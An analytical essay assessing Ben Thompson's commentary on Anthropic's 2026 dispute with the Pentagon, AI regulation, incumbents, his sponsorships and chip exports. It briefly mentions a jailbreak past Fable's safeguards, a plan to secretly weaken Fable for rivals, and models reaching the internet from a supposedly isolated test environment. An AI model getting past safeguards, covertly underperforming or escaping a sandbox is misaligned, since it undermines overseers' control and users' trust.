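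Parts of the essay support him. His claim that a government would have an incentive to destroy a private nuclear power is a prediction, which a person can make with regret. But he also wrote that cheering for an unelected executive to make these decisions leads to an even more despotic future, and that he would rather not hand the future of humanity to Amodei. Near the end, he combined a judgment and a prediction in one sentence, writing that he was against an executive having such control but that, "more pertinently, the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it."

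The one-line summary of the essay on Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* page has the same ambiguity. It describes Anthropic's concerns as legitimate and its position as "intolerable and misaligned with reality", but does not specify who finds the position intolerable. Even in the interview, Thompson spoke of "my prescription for Anthropic to give in". He acknowledged that the NSA could then go on using legal loopholes in ways that sweep up Americans' data, which he thinks is bad, and he described the decision as a choice between bad options.

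Thompson predicted coercion, disliked at least some of it, and advised Anthropic to yield. Those views are compatible, and many lawyers give clients similar advice, but a lawyer advising a client in private has no duty to judge the other side. Thompson was writing for the public, and his readers would learn much more about Amodei's errors than about Hegseth's. His regret about this seems sincere.

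### Does refusing to sell mean controlling the military?

Thompson wrote that Anthropic was insisting on "controlling the U.S. military". But a company does not control the military by refusing to supply it. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and OpenAI reached an agreement with it within hours. Thompson acknowledges this in the essay, where he suggests that the standoff could be ending as it should, with Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems and an alternative in its place. On TBPN, he said he supported the principle that a private company may choose what to sell. Yet losing the contract is not one of the two possibilities he gives Anthropic.

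A better argument for the government is that an army that builds its operations around a model needs to know the model will work. Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon while limiting how it could use Claude, which was already part of classified systems. According to a Semafor report that Thompson quotes, an Anthropic official discussed the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with an executive at Palantir, a contractor whose platform carried Claude. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved of the raid and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute,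 a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates too much uncertainty.

Anthropic made this worry more credible in June with its plan to secretly weaken Fable for rival developers. Thompson wrote that the company had "willfully validated some of its critics' worst fears" about its being a supply-chain risk. He was right, even though Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, because a general can plan around a limit written into a contract but not around a hidden change to the software.

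Even so, the worry justifies only removing Claude from military systems, not banning contractors from using it for unrelated business. Lin also found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

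Thompson's view of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon makes his position less clear. As he understood it, the Pentagon would make its own decisions about weapons within the law, while OpenAI could build its models to refuse domestic surveillance. He joked that the two sides had agreed to a jailbreaking competition, in which the government would try to get around the model's restrictions, and then said this was "probably the good place to come down on". But under that arrangement, private executives still decide that their product will not spy on Americans, which is half of what Anthropic had asked for.

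### The order that took Fable offline

On Friday, June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no specific reason, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had apparently reported the problem.

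Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that it was unclear which officials had acted or how serious the jailbreak was. The software developer Simon Willison quoted an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic. A July episode description from the podcast ekatechnology (2026) mentions Fable's re-release and says Anthropic was by then blocking the jailbreak technique more than 99% of the time.

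Thompson first responded on June 15, writing that too many facts were in dispute for him to add much, but that he had already explained why such a conflict was inevitable. Two days later, he concluded in the summary of his update that the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable, but that is ultimately Anthropic's responsibility". In a note that week, he suggested the simplest explanation was that "people still don't really understand how AI works", then returned to his point that Anthropic habitually makes self-serving choices with a clear conscience.

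Holding Anthropic responsible makes some sense. It had itself called Mythos too dangerous to release, so it should have expected officials to take a reported hole in Fable's safeguards seriously. Thompson asked why the company would fight a government that was doing "exactly what you claim to want". But officials who shut down a product used worldwide also have a responsibility to understand it first and to give their reasons. If they really wanted a change of attitude from Anthropic, Thompson had predicted their behaviour well in March. That motive would make their behaviour worse, and a government that withdraws a product to get more deference from its maker deserves criticism even from someone who expected it.

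### Is he partisan?

Birchler believes that Thompson is easier on Trump's administration than he was on Joe Biden's. Thompson was outraged, Birchler recalls, when Biden's staff sent Twitter links to posts they thought broke its rules, but he told Anthropic to give way when Trump's government threatened it over terms it would not change. Birchler also says that Thompson found clever reasoning behind Trump's tariffs and wrote about Biden in the week that a federal regulator threatened a television network over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Birchler listens to Stratechery's podcast every day and says he has heard nothing close to the level of criticism that Thompson directed at Biden's administration.

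These are the memories of one attentive listener, who admits he has biases and could be wrong about Thompson's motives. No one seems to have compared the two periods systematically. Thompson also has a principled reason for treating Anthropic differently from Twitter. He told TBPN that he had been on both sides of the question of when a government may compel a company, and that AI might be an exception to the usual rules because it could become a source of power in its own right. He insisted that his point applied to any politician, not just Trump. That could explain the difference, but not the tariffs or Kimmel.

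Thompson told his subscribers that the June order was very likely wrong, which counts against the crudest version of the charge, that he is a loyal defender of the administration. But the episode gives some support to a milder version, that he expects less of this government and leaves companies to deal with its mistakes.

Hostility to Anthropic explains Thompson's response at least as well as sympathy for Trump does. In the March essay, he also called Biden's executive order on AI "very misguided" and named Anthropic as one of the main forces behind it. In June he treated an unexplained order from Washington as inevitable, but in September, when Amodei asked the government to help slow AI down, he found the idea of a national regulator repellent. He can consistently predict that governments will take control of AI and hate the prospect, but we would then expect him to have shown more of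 that hatred in March and June, when the government was using its power against Anthropic.

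## Does his analysis favour incumbents and follow Silicon Valley opinion?

Thompson's hostility to Anthropic complicates another complaint, that he sides with powerful technology companies. He does tend to analyse a market from the position of the company winning it. But his policy views come more from a general distrust of regulation than from loyalty to incumbents, and in 2026 they put him at odds with the leaders of several frontier labs.

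### Does explaining dominance excuse it?

When a strategy writer concludes that a company won because customers preferred it, the company can easily seem to deserve its position, and readers may forget the suppliers with nowhere else to sell and the start-ups that never found funding. Critics can point to Thompson's 2019 response to Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up large technology companies, in which he wrote that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple "dominate because consumers like them" (excerpted in 24/7 Wall St., 2019).

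People mostly make this charge informally. The fullest criticism we found from an antitrust writer is a 2020 essay by Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy. It predates the AI boom, and in the passages Thompson quoted in his reply, Wu does not accuse him of favouring incumbents. Wu argued that Thompson knew too little law and economics and wrongly treated digital markets as fundamentally new. He compared this to someone in the 1920s noticing that popular brands become more popular and deciding that the old rules of competition no longer applied. Wu thought this view hid ordinary sources of power, such as Amazon's warehouses or the trouble of leaving Gmail. He also asked why Google paid Apple billions for distribution if the best product wins anyway.

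Thompson replied that he had never counted Amazon's shops as an aggregator, because every extra order costs money to fulfil. Google can serve another searcher for almost nothing, and he thinks this is why it reached 88% of the American search market when Walmart had only about 15% of its own market. He agreed that defaults matter. He estimated that the Apple deal covered $26.9 billion of Google's American revenue, and that losing a quarter of those searches would cost Google $6.7 billion. He therefore supported the Justice Department's lawsuit against Google, though he called such deals "frosting on an Aggregation cake", meaning they were secondary to Google's strength as an aggregator.

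Thompson's numbers partly support Wu. If a default setting is worth billions, many people are not choosing the best search engine each time they search. Thompson could still be right that Google was dominant before it signed the contracts. In that case, banning the contracts would leave most of Google's power in place, and under his theory regulators would have little hope of reducing it.

People who want tougher rules have also found his work useful. Boing Boing's *Distinguishing between "platforms" and "aggregators" in competition law* (2019) used his distinction between platforms, such as Windows, which other companies cannot do without, and aggregators, which are merely convenient. The post welcomed regulation of big technology companies but warned, as Thompson has, that badly designed rules could cement their dominance.

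His recent writing on AI agents supports the charge better than anything in the dispute with Wu. In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, he predicts that most people will use a single agent for everything, and that apps and services will become interchangeable suppliers "scrapping for crumbs". He thinks Meta and Microsoft have the early advantage because Meta reaches nearly everyone on earth and Microsoft nearly every employee. He may well be right, but he is describing a gatekeeper more powerful than Google, and he does not discuss in the essay whether anyone should prevent it.

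Thompson gives more attention to people outside the industry in *AI on the Ballot*, his response to the November 2026 midterm elections. *The End of Jensen* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026) featured it as the week's video. Voters had backed nearly every local measure against data centres. Thompson pointed out that American factory towns had no say when companies moved production to China, whereas a data centre needs local permission. He had already argued that builders should simply pay residents for that permission. Yet of the ten consequences he lists, eight concern companies or investors, one concerns China, and only the last concerns ordinary people. He does suggest, however, that a slower build-out may be "a break we needed".

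### Who gains from regulation?

Thompson's best-known argument against AI regulation is that it protects incumbents. Stratechery's November 2023 article *Attenuating Innovation (AI)* attacks Biden's executive order on AI. It begins with Bill Gates blaming an antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in mobile phones. Thompson calls this nonsense, since Microsoft had a mobile operating system eight years before the first Android phone. He concludes that readers should always examine the motives of people with something at stake.

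Thompson applied this to a letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He counted 30 signatories from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, 81 from Google and seven from Microsoft, but none from Apple or Amazon and only two junior employees from Meta. The companies that were ahead in AI seemed the most eager to alarm Washington. The order also allowed registered and approved companies to exceed its limits on models, which he thought would suit large companies best.

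The count is suggestive but has other explanations. Companies with large AI research labs employ more people who worry about AI, and many of the letter's signatories were academics with no product to protect. Google does not fit the pattern neatly either. Thompson, who called his own reading "ultra-cynical", had to give Google a separate motive, which was that caution suited a company struggling to release products that might hurt its existing business.

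By 2026 Thompson was applying the same suspicion to a lab that had fallen behind. In *Frontier Overhangs*, he was "not sure it's a coincidence" that Anthropic wanted to pace the frontier just when OpenAI had taken the lead. In 2023 he had suspected the labs of wanting regulation because they were ahead. A company could have either motive, but if being ahead and being behind both count as evidence of self-interest, we cannot use the argument to tell whether a warning is sincere. Thompson thinks Anthropic's beliefs conveniently fit its business interests, whereas Karpf thinks Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his self-interest and that Amodei cannot see it.

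Thompson also dislikes many rules aimed at incumbents. In the 2023 essay, he repeated his objections to a bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar that would have applied only to companies worth more than $550 billion. He suspected that technology had grown so fast partly because the government had mostly left it alone. The fairest version of the charge that he favours incumbents is probably that avoiding most rules, whether they help or burden large companies, lets those companies keep the positions they already have. His support for the Google lawsuit is an exception.

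Matt Birchler suspects that Thompson goes easier on Trump, including on AI regulation. In Birchtree's *The Trump admin suddenly wants to regulate AI models*, he quoted the objections from Thompson's 2023 essay beside a similar plan from Trump's administration. However, in September 2026, with Trump in office, Thompson rejected any national AI regulator, which suggests that his position on this issue, at least, does not depend on the president's party.

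### Open models and the money behind AI

Thompson's support for open models is evidence against a simple bias towards incumbents, since free models put pressure on the frontier labs' prices. According to Stratechery's summary of a July 2026 essay, the labs will survive Chinese competition, but America needs open alternatives of its own.

He has also warned investors about Nvidia, the most important supplier of the AI boom. In *Nvidia's Risky Business*, he compared its funding schemes to the banker Jay Cooke's ill-fated deal with the Northern Pacific railway in 1870. Technology companies first paid for data centres with their own cash. By the time of an interview described in 龙's Chinese report *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, they had exhausted the debt markets in about a year and Google had begun issuing shares. Nvidia was assembling $500 billion in projects to attract pension funds and the money that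 insurers hold to pay future claims. A data centre takes years to earn back its cost, so the money could run out before then.

Thompson also explained how Nvidia's profit margins can look healthier than they are. Nvidia agrees to cover 25% of the risk for some smaller cloud companies if they commit to buying computing power until 2030. Lenders then charge those companies less because Nvidia would share the losses. He regards this as a hidden discount, because Nvidia takes on risk instead of cutting its prices.

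An analyst who wanted to please the industry would not have chosen to warn about Nvidia. Even so, Thompson thinks AI needs all the computing power now under construction, and his doubts are about timing. His warning also leaves two other incumbents, Google and Amazon, in a strong position, since he names them as Nvidia's real long-term rivals because they can raise money more cheaply.

### Who pays him, and who talks to him?

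Thompson's ethics policy is strict for a one-man business. In *About*, he says that no company pays him for his opinions, that he holds no individual stocks in companies he writes about, and that he pays his own way to company events. Since 2016 he has refused consulting and speaking work from companies he covers. Before then he spoke once at Google and did small projects for Atlassian, Okta and Dropbox. He still gives speeches to other clients for fees between $400,000 and $1 million. About 2,200 subscribers paying $15 a month would bring in the lowest of those fees in a year. *About* does not name these clients.

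Stripe's sponsorship, which began on October 21, 2026, is a larger conflict of interest. Thompson added a paragraph to his policy saying that he makes "no claims of objectivity" about the company. He promised to disclose the relationship in every post where it might be relevant. Stripe's contract gives him full editorial independence, and he wrote that he would still be paid if he called for its chief executive, Patrick Collison, to be fired.

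He also admitted that he had never been truly objective about Stripe. His subscription business depended on Stripe's software from the start, his company's subscription software runs on it, and he is friends with Patrick and John Collison, who were among his earliest readers. He had tried to put this aside, but he wrote less about Stripe and its industry. Disclosure does little to correct that kind of bias, because readers cannot see the articles he decided not to write. He thinks a formal deal will free him to cover them more.

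The conflict extends to his AI commentary, because Stripe wants AI companies to bill through it and AI agents to pay through it. Stripe's advertisements, which encourage users of Meta's agent, Muse, to give it a Stripe wallet, now run beside essays in which Thompson calls Muse the best agent he has tried. He praised Muse in September, before he announced the deal, so Stripe's money is unlikely to explain the praise. Another advertisement, written in Thompson's voice, uses Stripe's data on 72,000 software businesses to suggest that investors had exaggerated the damage from AI. It does not mention that these businesses may not be typical, since they all use Stripe. Readers can see that it is an advertisement, but it makes an argument about one of his main subjects.

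Interviews create a subtler pressure. The Stratechery guests that Acquired listed just before the publication's tenth anniversary all ran or had founded companies, and they included Sundar Pichai of Google and Pat Gelsinger of Intel. In October 2026 Thompson interviewed Shyam Sankar of Palantir, the defence contractor whose executive had reported Anthropic to the Pentagon. Such guests know far more about their businesses than outsiders do, but they choose what to reveal and can decline the next invitation. Interviews about company strategy are much less likely to include people affected by a company's products, such as those whom Palantir's software tracks.

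He sometimes challenges his guests, as when he pressed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about its models reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test environment. He has also interviewed the policy analyst Gregory Allen about chip controls. His contacts probably also give him information outside the interviews. After he wrote that Anthropic's profits left out the cost of training models, he added a correction that began "I am told" without naming his source.

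### The argument about chips and Taiwan

Thompson's opposition to strict export controls suits Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, but his argument for it is about Taiwan. He lived in Taipei on and off for over two decades and moved back to the United States in 2025. He set out the argument that year in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* and returned to it during the Pentagon dispute.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China claims Taiwan and, in Thompson's view, now has the military advantage there. But China also needs TSMC's chips, which gives it a strong reason to leave the island alone. If the United States cuts China off from advanced chips, China would lose less in a war that destroyed TSMC. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons. If AI matters that much and China cannot have it, Thompson argues, China's best move may be to destroy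 TSMC so that nobody can have it. He complains that Amodei never acknowledges this risk.

Thompson admits that his policy has a serious drawback, since access to better chips would probably bring China autonomous weapons much sooner. The deterrent may also be weaker than he suggests. Export controls cover only some chips, so China would still lose a great deal if it destroyed TSMC. American companies would also keep their existing data centres, so an attack could leave China further behind for years.

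A bigger difficulty is that China is trying to make its own advanced chips. Thompson has described a Huawei supercomputer that makes up for weaker chips by using many more of them and far more electricity. He expects China's plentiful power to become a huge advantage once its chips improve. At that point TSMC would no longer protect Taiwan, whatever the United States had sold. His policy therefore gains time, and Amodei can say the same of export controls. The choice between the two policies depends on whether an attack on Taiwan or a Chinese lead in military AI is more urgent, and neither man can measure that.

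Sharp is much less sympathetic to Nvidia. When Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on November 12, 2026, Sharp wrote that Huang had spent four years putting his own judgement above the government's, and that his downfall was inevitable. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later, according to Dotson's *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

### Which part of Silicon Valley does he agree with?

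By 2026 Silicon Valley was openly divided over AI policy. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman agreeing with Amodei's September proposal and promising to adopt its plan for independent evaluators. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also backed the proposal. Amodei's more detailed November plan would let the government block risky training, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture". We found no statement from Huang on either plan.

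Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at a16z, had made the same accusation about Biden's order in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software. He also directed readers to an open letter from leaders in open-source AI.

| Issue | Thompson's position | Closest to him | Furthest from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI regulation | Against Biden's order and a national regulator, but for new surveillance laws | Sinofsky, Sacks | Amodei |
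| Open models | Wants more of them, made in America | Sinofsky | Amodei |
| Chip exports to China | Wants China to keep depending on TSMC and American technology | Huang | Amodei |
| Pacing the frontier | Against a government-led slowdown, though labs may slow themselves | Sacks | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk |

Thompson's views are closest to those of investors and chip companies, and on the Pentagon dispute he agreed with Palmer Luckey, who sells weapons. His views on pacing are far from those of the lab leaders, and further still from those of the more than 1,100 AI company employees who asked the government in July 2026 to help slow automated AI development. Amodei disagrees with him in every row of the table, so it shows a long disagreement with Amodei as well as a pattern of agreement with others.

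The dates do not suggest that Thompson simply repeats what his allies say. By September 12, Amodei and Altman had both called for pacing. According to Stratechery's summary, Thompson rejected the idea on September 14, two months before Sacks attacked the November plan. Others published a business reading of pacing before *Frontier Overhangs*, including Albergotti five days earlier, but Thompson had already explained Anthropic's safety policies in commercial terms in June.

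Sinofsky, an a16z partner, did write first in 2023, and he visibly influenced Thompson's essay, which quoted him and said Thompson fully endorsed his conclusion. But Thompson does not always admire the firm's politics. When its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump, Stratechery's summary of Thompson's update called the endorsement "a narrow expression of naked self-interest". Thompson had also objected to the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, before it took effect in 2018, because he feared it would entrench companies like Google. That was years before investors began arguing that AI regulation protects large companies.
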